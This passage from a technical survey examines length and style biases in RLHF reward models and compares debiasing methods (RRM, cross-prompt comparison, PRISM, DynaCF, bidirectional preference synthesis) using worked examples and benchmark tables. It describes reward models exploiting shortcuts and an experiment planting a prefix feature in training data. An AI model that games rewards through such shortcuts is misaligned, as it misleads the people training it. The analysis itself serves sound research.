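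The benchmark isn't well suited to the question either. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) splits RewardBench pairs by whether the preferred response is longer or shorter. Results from the 80/20 experiment on those two groups would have shown directly whether the remedy helped when the preferred response was shorter and whether it harmed accuracy when the preferred response was longer.

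Even then, equal accuracy on the two groups wouldn't show that the model uses length correctly. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often value detail and that some ask for longer answers. A reward model whose scores didn't depend on length would do well on many RewardBench pairs but still fail when a user asked for one sentence.

RewardBench uses only one prompt for each pair of responses, so it can't detect when a model fails to reverse its preference after the prompt changes. Mao and colleagues could have tested for this in the second experiment by keeping some SHP pairs out of training, scoring both responses with and without the added request, and counting how often the order changed when it should. The best pairs would have been ones in which both comments answer the question, so that obeying the request didn't mean preferring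 an irrelevant comment, such as the one about raspberry stains.

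## Changing the training pairs to weaken response features

In the experiments on length, Mao and colleagues chose which existing pairs a reward model should train on first. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) instead adds new pairs by placing responses under prompts that they don't answer. A model can often rank ordinary pairs by style, but style doesn't show that a polished answer about wine stains fails to answer a question about vaccines. Training on such pairs therefore pushes the model to use the prompt.

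### Two possible causes of a label

Liu and colleagues draw a causal diagram in which two quantities can influence a rater's choice. The first, S, is how much better one response answers the prompt than the other, so it depends on the prompt and both responses. The second, A, depends only on the responses and covers features such as length, bold type and stock openings. They want only S to affect the reward model's preferences.

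Ordinary data may not show whether the reward depends on S or A, because the two can rise and fall together. Changing the prompt while keeping the same two responses separates their effects, because it changes S but not A.

### One record becomes fifteen

For the exam prompt about vaccines, the rater preferred the four-paragraph answer to the single sentence. The method draws two other records at random, say the stain question and the dinner request. Each adds a chosen and a rejected response, making six responses and 15 pairs under the exam prompt.

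| Pair under the exam prompt | Number of pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Four paragraphs and single sentence | 1 | Four paragraphs win, as before |
| Four paragraphs and a borrowed response | 4 | Four paragraphs win |
| Single sentence and a borrowed response | 4 | Single sentence wins |
| Two borrowed responses | 6 | Tie |

A tie sets the target probability to one half, so the loss is lowest when the model assigns equal rewards to both members of the pair. The third row assumes that even a rejected response is an acceptable answer to its own prompt.

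A response-only scorer does best on the 14 new pairs by giving every response the same score, because each response wins as often as it loses. Each record's responses are also borrowed for two other records. The four-paragraph answer, for example, wins four new pairs under its own prompt. In each of the two other records, it loses to the two responses that belong there and ties with the three other borrowed responses. Every response therefore has four wins, four losses and six ties.

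The original pair still rewards length, but it now has less influence. If a tie counts as half a win, the longer response in the 80/20 data would win (0.8 + 14 × 0.5) / 15 = 52% of the time. The best gap for a length-only scorer would fall from 1.39 to 0.08.

Liu and colleagues used only some of the new pairs. They started from 700,000 comparisons, trained an ordinary model, and ran it on a random half of the new pairs. They kept those where its prediction differed from the target probability by at least 0.2. The final set had 2.4 million pairs including the originals, so they kept only about a third of the new pairs they checked. The ordinary model's predictions were already close to the target on the rest, which suggests that it could often identify off-topic responses.

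### What the added pairs improved

The reward model in these experiments is a pairwise ranker. It takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that the first response is better, without scoring either one separately. The table shows its accuracy on RewardBench for two sizes of Gemma 2.

| Size | Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
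| 9B | Ordinary | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| 9B | With added pairs | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |
| 2B | Ordinary | 96.5% | 42.5% | 72.7% | 72.3% | 71.0% |
| 2B | With added pairs | 97.2% | 49.0% | 72.7% | 70.1% | 72.3% |

Chat Hard improved most at both sizes, which makes sense because it includes the LLMBar items in which the rejected response answers a neighbouring instruction.

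The effect was larger on the answers the rankers selected. When the 9B ranker chose the best of 64 answers, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.5% to 62.8%, and the average answer shrank from 2,992 to 1,770 characters. With DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, but the unadjusted win rate rose only from 41.1% to 43.3%.

Liu and colleagues also planted a response feature by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. They then added the prefix at random to the candidates in best-of-n. The ordinary ranker picked answers with the prefix more often than the ranker trained on the added pairs.

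These results come from a ranker, but the earlier comparison by Mao and colleagues suggests that the approach also helps Bradley-Terry models.

### Recognising the topic is not enough

The added pairs teach a reward model to prefer an answer to the current prompt over an answer to a different one. A model can learn this perfectly and still rank relevant answers by length. Suppose it gives 0 to any off-topic response, 5 to a short response on topic and 6 to a long one. Under the exam prompt, the four paragraphs score 6, the single sentence scores 5 and the borrowed responses score 0, which fits all 15 labels. When someone asks for one sentence about vaccines, both answers are still on topic, so the four paragraphs score 1 point higher than the single sentence.

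Training on the augmented data does not necessarily remove the influence of A, although Liu and colleagues state as a proposition that it does. In the example, the new pairs stop a model from using length alone, but it can still fit every label while using length whenever both responses are relevant.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a similar use of ties, in which two answers to one question are labelled a tie when paired with an irrelevant question. The stated aim is for the model to reward bullet points only if the content is relevant. That is an improvement, but the same rule, applied to length, fails in the vaccine example.

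A reward model has to read the prompt more carefully when the rejected response is slightly off topic than when it is about something unrelated, such as wine stains. For the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote prompts to be slightly off topic. A strong language model's answer to the rewritten prompt became the rejected response to the original prompt, and a weaker model supplied the chosen response. But the off-topic answer is always the rejected one, so these pairs don't show when an answer that is right for one prompt becomes wrong for another.

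Some evidence suggests that matching a response to its prompt and judging its quality are separate skills. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small decoder to predict a vector representing the prompt from a response's features. A low prediction error means that the response closely reflects its prompt. On 300 test pairs, the error was lower for the chosen response than for a restyled version of it up to 87.7% of the time. But the decoder did no better than chance at telling chosen responses from rejected ones. It is simple and may capture little beyond the topic, so a better decoder might distinguish them. Still, its failure fits the vaccine example, where both answers are clearly about vaccines.

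### Do mismatched pairs damage useful preferences?

Mao and colleagues object that mismatched pairs can disturb meaningful preferences. Tie labels are the most obvious worry. A correct proof and a flawed one are equally useless answers to a question about dinner, but teaching a model to score them equally could weaken its preference for correct proofs, which it needs for other prompts.

Liu and colleagues concede a version of this in an appendix. If a prompt asks how to break into a car and the rejected response explains how, their rules label that response as better than a harmless borrowed answer about stains. The rules also label a safe and an unsafe borrowed response as a tie. Liu and colleagues suggest filtering out such pairs with a separate safety model, but leave this to future work.

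Their results support the objection only in part. Safety rose by 5.4 points for the larger model and stayed the same for the smaller one, so the questionable labels did no visible harm there. Reasoning fell by 4.0 and 2.2 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that response features affect mathematics and code less, which would explain a lack of improvement but not a fall. They come closer to explaining the fall in the appendix, where they mention the "context-free nature" of reasoning. An arithmetic mistake is visible in the response and bad under almost any prompt, so a method that treats every prompt-free preference as an error could well weaken the preference for correct arithmetic.

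Leaving out the ties changed little for the DPO models. The length-adjusted win rate fell from 52.5% to 51.7%, and the MT-Bench score rose from 8.31 to 8.44. This comparison covers only the tuned language models, so it doesn't show whether the ties caused the fall in Reasoning. A developer worried about the ties could apparently drop them with little effect on these scores.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

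Sun and colleagues also combine prompts, but they leave each response with the prompt it answers. An annotator might see a vaccine question with its answer and a stain question with its answer, and decide which is the better answer to its own question. The Bradley-Terry probability becomes

P(first preferred) = σ( r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂) )

which is the usual formula without the requirement that the prompts match.

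Enough comparisons across prompts would give the scores for all prompts a common zero point, because adding c(x) to every score for a prompt x now changes the gap between the two compared scores by c(x₁) − c(x₂).

The effect on reversals is less direct. If we split the network's vector into prompt, response and combined parts as before, the difference between the two vectors is

[ p(x₁) − p(x₂) ] + [ q(y₁) − q(y₂) ] + [ m(x₁, y₁) − m(x₂, y₂) ]

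The prompt part now contributes to learning, but it can't change the order of two responses to the same prompt. The response part also remains, so if longer answers tend to win across prompts, the model can learn a general preference for length from these comparisons, as it does from ordinary ones.

Sun and colleagues recommend the method for a different reason. They expect it to produce more accurate labels because they assume that annotators make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality. In one of their examples, answers to the same prompt have normally distributed quality and annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling the variance raises this to 72.5%. Answers to different prompts vary more in quality because some prompts get better answers than others. If the average quality of answers varies between prompts as much as individual answers vary within a prompt, the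 variance doubles. The paper proves that, under fairly general assumptions, comparing across prompts never lowers the average accuracy of the labels.

Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons picked better answers in best-of-500 sampling than those trained on the same number of ordinary comparisons. To find out when this helps, Sun and colleagues generated ten answers to each prompt and formed two kinds of ordinary pairs. Cross-prompt comparison helped a lot when they paired the two middle-ranked answers, where ordinary training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and helped less when they paired the best answer with the worst. Randomly drawn answers differed about as little as the middle-ranked ones, so the method could help in practice.

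However, an existing reward model replaced the human annotators, which matters more here than in most simulations. A person may find it very hard to say whether a vaccine explanation is better than a set of stain instructions, but the simulated annotator only subtracts one score from the other. If it was trained on ordinary comparisons between responses to the same prompt, the zero point of its scores is arbitrary for each prompt. Some of the cross-prompt labels could then reflect those zero points instead of any difference in quality.

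### Penalising several response features together

Other methods keep the original pairs and try to make the score less sensitive to particular features. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, propose PRISM, which handles several features together. It measures length and variety of vocabulary directly, and GPT-4o rates qualities such as sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) from 0 to 10. The loss is

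loss = −log σ( gap − λ₁K ) + λ₂R

K measures how alike the two responses are on these features, from near 0 for very different responses to 1 for identical ones. Subtracting K trains the model to produce a slightly larger gap when the features can't explain the preference. R is the sum of the squared correlations between the reward and each feature across a batch of training examples.

The first adjustment is small. The weight λ₁ never exceeds 0.1, so for a pair with a gap of zero, the adjustment raises the correction factor from 0.5 to at most 0.525. The correlation penalty probably has a larger effect. Oddly, the features also include GPT-4o's rating of helpfulness, even though a reward model should surely reward helpfulness.

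PRISM scored 87.8% on RewardBench with Llama 3 8B, compared with 83.6% for a Bradley-Terry model built on the same language model. On RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of correct and incorrect responses, it averaged 71.0%, just above the 70.1% of the best existing model in the comparison. The scores PRISM gave to responses had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated strongly with length.

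Length can still determine preferences when the correlation is near zero. The penalty pools scores from different prompts, but adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores doesn't change which response is preferred. In this invented example, subtracting 0.5 from both scores under the second prompt brings the correlation to zero.

| Prompt | Response length | Original score | Shifted score |
|---|---|---|---|
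| First | 100 words | 0 | 0 |
| First | 200 words | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 300 words | 0 | −0.5 |
| Second | 400 words | 1 | 0.5 |

The correlation between length and score falls from 0.45 to 0, but the longer response still scores 1 point higher under both prompts. Calculating the correlation from the length and score gaps within each prompt would stop a model from lowering it while still favouring longer responses. Ye and colleagues' results don't show whether PRISM lowered its correlation this way, but the model got only 46.9% of RM-Bench's Hard items right. The incorrect response in these items has the more elaborate style, so PRISM still seems to have favoured style over correctness quite often.

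### Rewriting the chosen response to find fragile preferences

*DynaCF* tests each training pair for sensitivity to style. Fixed rules rewrite the chosen response by removing headings and bullet points, cutting repetition or toning down confident phrases. The prompt and the rejected response stay the same. If the gap changes a lot, the method concludes that the preference depended on presentation and gives the pair less weight in the Bradley-Terry loss:

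weight = max( 0.1, 1 − sensitivity )

Sensitivity is the average change in the gap over the rewritten versions, plus a penalty for versions that reverse the preference. If removing the bullet points lowers the gap from 1.5 to 0.9, the sensitivity is 0.6 and the pair keeps a weight of 0.4. Training recalculates the weights using the current model, since a pair that seems harmless early on may become sensitive later.

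| Model | Training | RM-Bench average | RM-Bench Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 69.0% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 72.2% | 49.8% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% | 68.0% |

Scores on Hard items rose by 8.7 and 4.6 points. The weights had to be recalculated during training, because setting them once beforehand lowered the smaller model's RM-Bench average to 66.4%, below ordinary training. Training on the rewritten responses as extra preference pairs gave slightly worse results than using them only to set the weights.

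### When the user asks for brevity

Both methods assume that presentation shouldn't affect the reward. Ye and colleagues explicitly list making a response longer or shorter among the changes that should ideally leave the reward unchanged. But when a user asks for one sentence, the response's length should affect the reward.

Suppose two vaccine answers have the same content but different lengths. The longer one has a prompt-free lead F of 1.2, and the prompt-related gap P is 1 for the exam prompt and −1 for the one-sentence prompt.

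| Reward model | Gap, exam prompt | Gap, one-sentence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Prompt-free gap removed | 1 | −1 |
| All sensitivity to length removed | 0 | 0 |

Removing F corrects the original model's missed reversal, but removing P as well makes the model score both responses equally under either prompt. Any small difference in tone would then give the same response the higher score under both prompts, so the model would miss the reversal again.

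PRISM's correlation penalty may not go that far. It acts on the average relationship between length and reward, so in principle a model could still favour long answers for some prompts and short ones for others. However, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* points out that forcing that average to zero could penalise useful detail, which takes more words.

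*DynaCF* has a more specific problem, because its rewriting rules depend on the type of task, not on what the user asked for. Suppose a user asks for a bulleted packing list, and the chosen response has bullets while the rejected one is a paragraph. A model that has learned to follow the request should lower its score for the chosen response when the bullets are removed. If the gap between the chosen and rejected scores falls from 2 to −0.5, the pair's weight drops to the minimum of 0.1, and the method discards most of the training signal from a pair that shows when formatting matters. With a model that ignores the request, the gap might not change, and the pair would keep its full weight. Skipping the rewrite whenever the prompt mentions format or length would avoid the clearest cases.

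### Rewarding the same feature under the right prompt

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, keep the feature and change the prompt so that the rejected response becomes the preferred one. In their example, a user asks for an answer in Chinese with exactly two bullet points, and a language model writes an otherwise good answer with three. Under the original prompt, a corrected version is preferred. Another language model then writes a second prompt that the three-bullet answer satisfies, so that answer is preferred under the new prompt. The method excludes responses with factual errors or unsafe content, since a new prompt shouldn't make those acceptable.

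Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with DPO on 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones. They tested the implied reward on 146 new response pairs, each under both prompts.

| Training data | Correct under original prompt | Correct under second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 duplicates of ordinary pairs | 99.3% | 6.8% |
| Plus 282 pairs with mechanically reversed constraints | 95.9% | 32.9% |
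| Plus 282 pairs with matching second prompts | 100.0% | 62.3% |

When trained only on ordinary pairs, the model missed at least 92% of the reversals. DPO's implied reward starts at zero for every response, so the model must have learned to prefer the corrected version during training and applied that preference to prompts where it was wrong. Adding the matching prompts cut missed reversals to 38%, although the average gap under the second prompt was only just above zero.

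In another control, the researchers kept the reversed pairs but shuffled their second prompts, creating mismatches similar to those in *RRM*. The resulting model averaged 33.2% on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, compared with 34.4% when trained only on ordinary pairs and 35.5% when the reversed pairs had matching prompts. Reversed labels seem to help only when the prompt explains why the preference changed.

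The labels look sound, since the majority of three annotators agreed with the reversed preference 99% of the time in a blind check of 200 items. However, the results come from DPO's implied reward, and in *RMGAP* such rewards followed the prompt less well than those of separate reward models. A separate Bradley-Terry reward model might therefore miss fewer reversals without the extra pairs and gain less from adding them.
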